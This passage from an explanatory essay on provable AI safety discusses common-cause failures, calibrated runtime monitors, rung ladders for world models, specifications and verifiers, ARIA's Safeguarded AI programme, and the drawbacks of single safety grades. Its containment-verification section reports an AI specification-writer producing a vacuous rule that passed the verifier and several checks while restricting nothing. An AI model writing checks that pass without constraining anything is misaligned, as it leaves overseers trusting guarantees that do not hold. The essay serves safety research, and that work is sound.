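This is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does.

In practice, engineers have only estimates of these probabilities, and the same discovery can change both. If the main channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needed, the backup's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both channels, and assume that any such cause would defeat the whole system. Using P_A and P_B for the engineers' estimates when there is no common cause, the bound becomes

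C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

They consider 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for P_A and 0.01 for P_B to be plausible, conservative values. The bound is then about 0.00002. If the engineers reduce both P_A and P_B to 0.0001, the product becomes a thousand times smaller, but the bound falls only to about 0.00001. Almost all the remaining doubt comes from C, because the system depends on the absence of common causes just as a guarantee depends on each of its premises. Littlewood and Rushby note the recommendation that no one claim a value of C below 0.00001 for British nuclear systems.

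They also describe a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that does not require independent beliefs about the two channels. If engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00000001. The claims multiply because either channel can prevent a system failure, and the doubts add because the calculation is valid only if both estimates are right.

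A backup can also depend on the main system in ways that are easy to miss. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. The selected computer could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which is more directly related to safety and would have given an earlier warning.

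### When a second check adds something

The value of a second check depends on how many errors it catches that the first one missed. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad world models and never rejects a good one. If the reviewer approves the warehouse model, the engineers' doubt falls from 0.05 to about 0.005. If a second reviewer would catch nine out of ten of the errors the first one missed, a second approval reduces the doubt to about 0.0005. But if the second reviewer relies on the same account of the warehouse and misses everything the first one missed, the doubt stays at about 0.005.

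Engineers should therefore look for checks that use different information, not just more checks. Ten AI reviewers that read the manager's account could all miss the heavy loads, but scales at the loading bay would reveal them the first day the robot carried machine parts.

Two checkers with unrelated errors still offer limited protection if someone looks for a case that triggers both errors. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two Lean kernels this way, through a different bug in each. Multiplying the rates at which two checkers fail by chance does not estimate how hard it is to build a proof that both wrongly accept.

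### Measuring confidence during operation

The engineers' doubts are averages over many situations, but a robot may be able to tell that an assumption is less likely to hold today. ModelPlex gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether measurements fit the model. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate probabilities instead:

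1. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula that states which combinations of assumptions are enough for safety. The formula uses "and" for assumptions that the proof needs together, and "or" for alternatives such as redundant sensors.
2. They build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and calibrate it on past data. If a monitor is well calibrated, the assumption holds on about 80% of the occasions when it reports 0.8.
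3. They combine the results according to the formula. One simple method treats the assumptions as independent. For "A and B", it multiplies the two confidences. For "A or B", it adds them and subtracts their product.

The system is safe whenever the formula holds. Ruchkin and colleagues use this to prove that if the combined confidence overstates the chance that the formula holds by at most e, it also overstates the chance of safety by at most e.

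They tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural-network controllers. One was an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps. Its proof assumed that the starting position and sensor errors were within a verified range, and that the car moved as the model predicted for the gentler of two slopes. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Its proof assumed that the vehicle had a suitable position and heading, and that it moved consistently with a model that didn't allow for a jammed fin, although the fin had a 33% chance of jamming in the simulation.

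A common score for such predictions is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Combining the monitors improved the score on both vehicles, and multiplying worked better than averaging:

| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting conditions or position | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the motion model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
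| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The average was also far more overconfident than the product. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the car's predictions by confidence level, the average overstated a group's chance of safety by up to 47 percentage points, and the product by up to 18. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car. The product is useful as a warning, but an error of 18 points is too large for a safety guarantee.

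The method predicts safety best when a broken assumption usually leads to failure. Both vehicles usually failed when an assumption was false: the car succeeded in only 18% of those cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%. In the warehouse, however, the floor is often wet when nobody is nearby, so a monitor that accurately detected wet floors would raise many alarms when nobody was in danger.

Ruchkin and colleagues warn that treating assumptions as independent may not be cautious enough if they share a cause of failure. When the individual confidences are accurate, whether this is a problem depends on the formula used to combine them. Suppose two assumptions each have a confidence of 0.95 and always fail together. If the system needs both to hold, multiplying the confidences gives about 0.90, which is lower than the true figure of 0.95. If it needs only one, the calculation gives 0.9975, but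 the true figure is still 0.95, so the probability that both fail is 20 times the calculated one.

The warehouse robot might need both kinds of calculation. Suppose its guarantee requires the braking model to be right and at least one of its two sensors to work. Confidence is 0.95 in the model and 0.9 in each sensor. If the sensors fail independently, the confidence that at least one works is 0.99. Confidence in the guarantee is then at most 0.95, the lower of the values for the model and the pair of sensors. Taking the minimum of all three individual values would give 0.9, which is too low because the robot doesn't need both sensors.

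If dust always disables both sensors together, the pair is no better than a single sensor. Confidence in the pair falls to 0.9, and it replaces the braking model as the weakest premise. The minimum rule therefore applies to premises that the guarantee needs together, but not to alternative supports for one premise. When any one support is enough, the premise is at least as well supported as its strongest support. How much the others add depends on how often they work when the strongest one fails.

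## Whether a single grade hides the weakest assumption

The engineers know that the world model is their weakest premise because they keep a separate doubt for each one. A customer or regulator may see only a single grade, such as "level 3" or "formally verified". The argument against such grades has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety guarantee needs all four assumptions.
2. A single grade gives the level of one assumption, or combines the levels of several.
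3. Systems with different weak assumptions can therefore have the same grade, so the grade doesn't show which assumption is weakest.

A guarantee nearly always needs all four assumptions, although designers can sometimes make one trivial. For example, a proof that a program never outputs a certain password needs almost no world model, because the rule concerns only the program's output, whereas a proof of a rule about injuries always needs one. Testing the rest of the argument requires an actual set of levels.

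### Three ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues provide levels for every assumption except hardware integrity. They arrange ways of building a world model, a specification and a verifier into separate ladders, each an ordered list of rungs:

| Rung | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data and design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
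| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Plain language that a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates with randomly varied details |
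| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks interpret some of the terms | Automated attacks that respond to the system's outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Rules that AI builds from parts, all of which people have audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
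| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely problems |
| 8 | | | The same search, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | A bound or proof short enough for people to read and check |

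W3 means rung 3 of the world-model ladder, and S and V likewise mark rungs of the specification and verifier ladders.

Dalrymple and colleagues order the rungs by how much safety each method would provide if people implemented it successfully. A rung therefore describes a method, not the chance that it worked. If experts had audited the warehouse engineers' equations and none had noticed that wet floors were missing, the world model would still be at W3.

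A rung can also leave out how likely failure is. V9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, but the bound can be any number, so a verifier would be at V9 whether it proved the chance of a collision to be at most 40% or zero. The step up to V10 may matter less than it seems. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider V9 sufficient, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

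The ladders have 6, 8 and 11 rungs, which makes 528 possible combinations. A grade with 528 values could give each combination its own code, but it would be a less readable version of a profile, which states each assumption's level. With only 11 grades, at least one grade must cover 48 or more combinations.

If a system's grade is its lowest rung, 64 combinations get a grade of 3. The world model alone is lowest in 28 of them, the specification alone in 14 and the verifier alone in 8, and the other 14 are ties. The conclusion that a single grade hides the weakest assumption is therefore correct for this grade, and some version of it holds for any grade much coarser than a profile.

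Whether this does any harm depends on what people use the grade for. Suppose the doubts about a second robot's assumptions are the same as those for the warehouse robot, but with two swapped, so that the doubt is 0.01 for the world model and 0.05 for the specification. The doubts add up to 0.06011 for both robots. An insurer who only wanted the probability that some assumption was false could reasonably treat the robots alike. But a brake monitor that removed nine-tenths of the doubt about the world model would reduce the warehouse robot's total to 0.01511 and the second robot's only to 0.05111. Anyone who wants to improve a system, monitor it or move it to a different building needs to know which assumption is weakest.

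This objection applies to anyone who quotes a level from one scale as if it described the whole system. It doesn't apply to Dalrymple and colleagues, who give no overall grade. They also point out that one system can use several levels of world model at once, for instance W5 for its sensors and something much weaker for its dealings with people. So even "W3" may itself summarize several levels. A robot with an excellent model of its brakes and a poor model of pedestrians has no single world-model level, and giving it one may hide the weaker part.

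### Why rungs on different ladders can't be compared

Suppose one robot has a human-readable proof about a black-box simulator that nobody has audited. Its profile is W1/S3/V10. Another has an audited world model and a verifier that has searched many possible situations and calculated how much it left uncovered. Its profile is W3/S3/V8. Someone who ranked them by verifier would prefer the robot with the unaudited simulator.

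Choosing the robot with the better proof would probably be a mistake. Suppose the doubt is 0.3 for its simulator and 0.00001 for its readable proof, while for the other robot it is 0.05 for the audited model and 0.01 for the search. Each robot's specification adds another 0.01. Leaving out hardware, the doubts add up to about 0.31 for the first robot and 0.07 for the second. The better proof removes almost 0.01 of doubt, but the simulator adds 0.25 compared with the audited model.

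Grading each robot by its lowest rung gives the right order here, since 1 is below 3. But this method assumes that rung 3 means the same thing on every ladder, and nothing in the ladders supports that. In W3/S3/V8, the world model and the specification tie for lowest. As fractions of their ladders, though, the world model is at 3/5 (0.60), the specification at 3/7 (0.43) and the verifier at 8/10 (0.80), so the specification is the weakest by this measure.

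The fractions are no better justified than the raw numbers. If researchers invented three new kinds of world model and added them above W3, that ladder would end at 8 instead of 5. W3 would drop from 0.60 to about 0.38, and the world model would replace the specification as the weakest assumption, even though the robot had not changed.

The basic problem is that each ladder only orders its own levels. The minimum rule doesn't need numbers, but it does need a single order covering every premise, to determine whether an audited world model is more or less certain than a handwritten specification. Without a common order, the ladders can rank one system at least as high as another only if it is at least as high on every ladder. For example, W3/S3/V8 ranks above W2/S3/V8. But the ladders can't rank the robot with the simulator against the robot with the audited model, because each is higher on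 one ladder.

Even comparisons within the specification ladder are doubtful, because the ladder mixes breadth with exactness. Moving from S3 to S6 broadens a specification from a few limited properties to comprehensive ones, but moving from S3 to S4 can make it less exact. The warehouse speed rule is at S3, and everyone can see what it requires. A rule that the robot must never endanger anyone, with a neural network judging what counts as danger, would be at S4. It might cover falling crates, which the speed rule doesn't, but nobody could tell exactly what it permitted.

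A high rung may not be useful, because people may want to rule out only a few harms. If a biosafety board only wants a machine that can't make the DNA sequences on its list, an S3 rule can be enough. Scoring that specification as three out of seven would mark it down for lacking what S7 adds, which is coverage of everything people might want in every context, even though the board needs none of that extra coverage.

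### How ARIA used the verifier levels

At least one public research funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has used the verifier ladder to define the machine-learning work it planned to fund. The definition is in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of ARIA's £59 million programme on AI and mathematical guarantees. The thesis first limited this work to methods that produce sound bounds. A revision added methods whose estimates are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, provided they incorporate adversarial training, and gave the new range as V7 to V9.

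That range includes levels on both sides of V8, the minimum that Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees require. A V9 result gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold if the world model is right. A V7 result gives only an estimate, which would become correct with unlimited computation but has no known limit on its current error.

Quoting only verifier levels was reasonable because the passage was about verification methods. The thesis deals with world models separately and requires teams of people to audit them, which corresponds roughly to W3. But a reader who remembered only "V7 to V9" would miss this requirement for world models.

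ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than expected, so ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses its applications on cybersecurity, and its 2026 funding call invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them.

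*Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026 by the new director, Ammann, quotes no levels. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. If Ammann is right, the verifier ladder will become less useful for comparing systems. Once a verified kernel is cheap to run, almost any developer can reach V9, and guarantees will differ mostly in their specifications and world models.

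### A guarantee rated "universal"

An AI agent acts through software called an agentic framework. The model outputs a request, such as a request to read a file, and the framework carries it out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving properties of the framework instead of the model. It treats the model as a procedure that might return any action, so the proof must show that the framework follows its policy whatever the model requests. The warehouse checker follows the same principle, since it doesn't rely on the planner being correct.

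The proof uses an abstract model of the framework and a more detailed one:

1. The abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Both models start in matching states, and every step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding effect.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching detailed step.

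By induction, the detailed model always obeys the policy. Moon and Varshney checked this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a small framework called PocketFlow. Their policy lets an agent read files only in its own workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

The paper rates safety methods on a single scale with three levels. An empirical guarantee covers tested cases, a distributional one covers inputs from an assumed distribution, and a universal one covers every possible value of the action. Containment verification is the only method in the paper's table rated universal.

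This scale ranks guarantees by how many cases they cover, not by how likely they are to hold. Moon and Varshney rate training a model on human feedback as distributional, so it ranks above running the model in a sandbox, which they rate as empirical. A sandbox may still be the more reliable way to stop an agent from reading private files.

Moon and Varshney are open about what the universal guarantee assumes, and their list fits the four premises well:

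- Specification adequacy: the policy has to express what people want.
- World-model fidelity: everything the agent can do to the outside world has to pass through the framework, and the model of the framework has to represent it.
- Verifier soundness: Dafny has to be right.
- Hardware integrity: the compiler, the Python runtime, the operating system and the physical machine have to work, along with a small piece of code that hands the model's actions to the framework.

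They recommend running a sandbox as well, because it can limit the damage from faults in the lower layers. They also say that a framework which lets the model run any command would gain little from the method. But none of this affects the rating, so a framework can have universal guarantees whether its policy is excellent or useless.

Something close to this happened in their own tests. They built a series of AI agents to write the specifications and proofs, and normally prevented the agent that wrote the safety property from seeing the framework's code, so that it wouldn't write a property that merely described what the code already did. They also ran the system without this barrier to measure its effect.

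One test program let an AI model read documents from an approved list. The template for safety properties had no field for documents, only lists of the tools the agent had used and the tools that were approved. With the barrier in place, the AI treated each document as a tool, so the rule that every tool must be approved worked for documents, despite the odd names.

Without the barrier, the AI left the list of used tools empty because documents weren't tools. The rule required every tool on the list to be approved, which is always true of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof, but the rule didn't restrict which documents the agent could read.

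This specification had also passed three checks designed to catch bad ones. The code had to be well formed, the proof had to fail when the researchers removed most of its content, and it had to fail when an AI introduced a plausible mistake. Those checks tested the part of the proof about how the program runs, and the empty rule was in a different part. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a check that each safety rule applies to at least one situation that can occur.

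The failure shows that two guarantees can share the highest rating even when only one of them controls which documents an agent reads. It arose in a comparison run, not in the recommended mode, so it isn't evidence that the normal method often produces empty rules.

### Levels in other fields

The US standards agency NIST used to apply the minimum rule to logging in. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2013) set out four levels of confidence that a person using a government website is who they claim to be. It set requirements in five areas, including how an agency checked someone's identity at registration and what kind of password or device the person used afterwards. The overall level was the lowest level achieved in any area.

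For example, a website that gave its users secure hardware keys without checking who they were would get level 1 overall, the same as a website with simple passwords and no identity checks. The grade was cautious, but it didn't reflect the added security of the keys.

Grassi, Garcia and Fenton (2017) abandoned the single level in the next edition. Agencies now choose one level for checking identity and another for the login method. Where one organisation vouches for users to another, agencies choose a third level for that exchange. Grassi and colleagues warn agencies not to assume these levels will be the same. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) replaced that edition and, according to Maler, a digital identity consultant, keeps the three separate levels.

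This precedent supports only part of the case against single grades. NIST made the change mainly for flexibility. Strong login security is valuable even when nobody knows the user's real name, and an agency may want that combination to protect privacy. A safety guarantee is different because it needs all its premises to hold, and nobody would deliberately combine an excellent proof with a bad world model. NIST's experience shows that a minimum discards useful information, but it doesn't show that the old grade led anyone to overestimate a system's security.

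The old NIST levels also had an advantage over the ladders for AI, because they shared a common scale. They came from a government scheme that set the required level according to the harm a mistaken identity could do, and each level had matching requirements in every area. Level 3 for registration and level 3 for passwords were therefore meant to suit the same risks, so it made sense to take the lowest level.

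Two industrial standards illustrate the same choice. SLSA, a security standard for software production, originally had levels that combined requirements from several areas, so an organisation got no credit for progress in one area until it had improved in all of them. In 2023 SLSA began to divide its levels into separate tracks. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, keeps a single scale of four integrity levels, but engineers can't claim a level if the hardware has too little redundancy or the development process wasn't rigorous enough for it, even when the calculated failure rate is very low.

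Dalrymple and colleagues compare such integrity levels with the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023, which sorted AI systems by how dangerous their capabilities were to decide what precautions they needed. A single level is less of a problem for setting how much protection a system needs than for describing how much it has, because one requirement can apply to all four premises.

### The case for a single grade

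Single grades are popular because a law can require level 3 and a buyer can compare two products at a glance. If the grade is the level of the system's weakest premise, a developer can't use an impressive proof to distract from a bad world model. When all premises are graded on a common scale, this grade also doesn't overstate any one of them, because every premise in a level 3 system is at least level 3. It is a less reliable guide to the whole system, because several premises at the lowest level leave more doubt than one.

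Grades that combine evidence by a formula are harder to defend because strong evidence for some claims can mask missing evidence for another, as Graydon and Holloway showed in 2017. A developer can make the problem worse by adding claims that are easy to support. Suppose a grade is the average confidence in 20 claims, of which 19 have a confidence of 0.99 and one, which has no support, has a confidence of 0. The average is about 0.94. If the developer adds 80 more claims at 0.99, the average rises to about 0.98, although one claim still has no support.

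Reporting each part separately still allows a yes-or-no decision about whether the robot may enter the warehouse, though the need for that decision is the best argument for a single grade. NIST requires agencies to choose each level separately, and a regulator of AI systems could likewise require at least W3, S3 and V8, together with a tested fault rate for the hardware. A developer whose system failed to meet these requirements would know what to fix, and the published levels would show which systems had only just passed.

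Publishing more than one number is also risky, because developers can advertise only the highest. They would probably advertise a robot with the profile W1/S3/V10 as "V10". Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to publish the whole profile whenever they quote any part of it.

### Grading the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot has a handwritten speed rule, which puts its specification at S3. Its equations are at W3 if experts have audited them. Its checker accepts only plans with a valid proof, which is V9. There is no ladder for hardware. Different forms of report would describe this robot very differently:

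| Form of report | Result | Weakest premise according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier rung alone | 9 | Not shown |
| Lowest rung | 3 | Not shown |
| Lowest fraction of a ladder | 0.43 | Specification |
| Sum of doubts | 0.06011 | Not shown |
| Profile of rungs | W3/S3/V9, hardware unrated | World model and specification tie, if rungs are comparable |
| Profile of doubts | World model 0.05, specification 0.01, hardware 0.0001, verifier 0.00001 | World model |

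The engineers have five times as much doubt about the world model as about the specification, but the fractions make the specification look like the weakest premise because its ladder is longer.

A profile of rungs is more informative than a single grade, but it still can't distinguish the warehouse robot from the second robot, because both are W3/S3/V9. The engineers' doubts do distinguish them, since the figures for the world model and the specification are swapped. But those figures are judgements, and an outsider can't tell whether 0.05 is reasonable.

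The report is more useful if it names the weakest premise and gives a reason, as in "The weakest premise is the world model, with a doubt of 0.05, because the stopping distance assumes a dry floor." A warehouse manager may have no opinion about the number but will know how often the floor is wet. The report should also define "weakest" because, as the earlier injury figures showed, the engineers may doubt the world model most and still prevent more injuries by improving the specification.

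A more thorough alternative is to list every assumption. Some people who discuss provable safety have suggested calling it "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved except for whatever the assumptions cover. For the warehouse robot, the list might begin like this:

- The brakes always slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.
- The sensors detect everyone who is close enough to matter.
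- The robot and its load never weigh more than 200 kilograms together.
- Limiting the robot's speed near people is enough to prevent the injuries that the rule is meant to prevent.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The computer and motors carry out the approved commands.
- The robot in the warehouse is the one that the proof describes.

Someone who worked in the building could challenge several of these assumptions at once without understanding the proof, because they would know about the spilled water, the heavy machine parts and the unstable stacks of crates. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a benefit of their approach. They point out that in other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions behind their safety calculations, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

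A long list can also hide the assumption that matters most among dozens that hardly anyone doubts, so each entry needs an estimate of how doubtful it is, or at least a note of the evidence for it. A list also includes only the assumptions someone has thought of. If the engineers had never considered the robot's weight, the list would omit it and still look complete.

Supporters of the "modulo assumptions" label have proposed measuring progress by how much engineers shrink the list. This works if shrinking means replacing an assumption with a weaker one. For example, the engineers could assume a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, so the proof would still hold on the wet floor. Counting the entries would be a bad measure, because the engineers could replace the entire list with the single assumption that nothing will go wrong.
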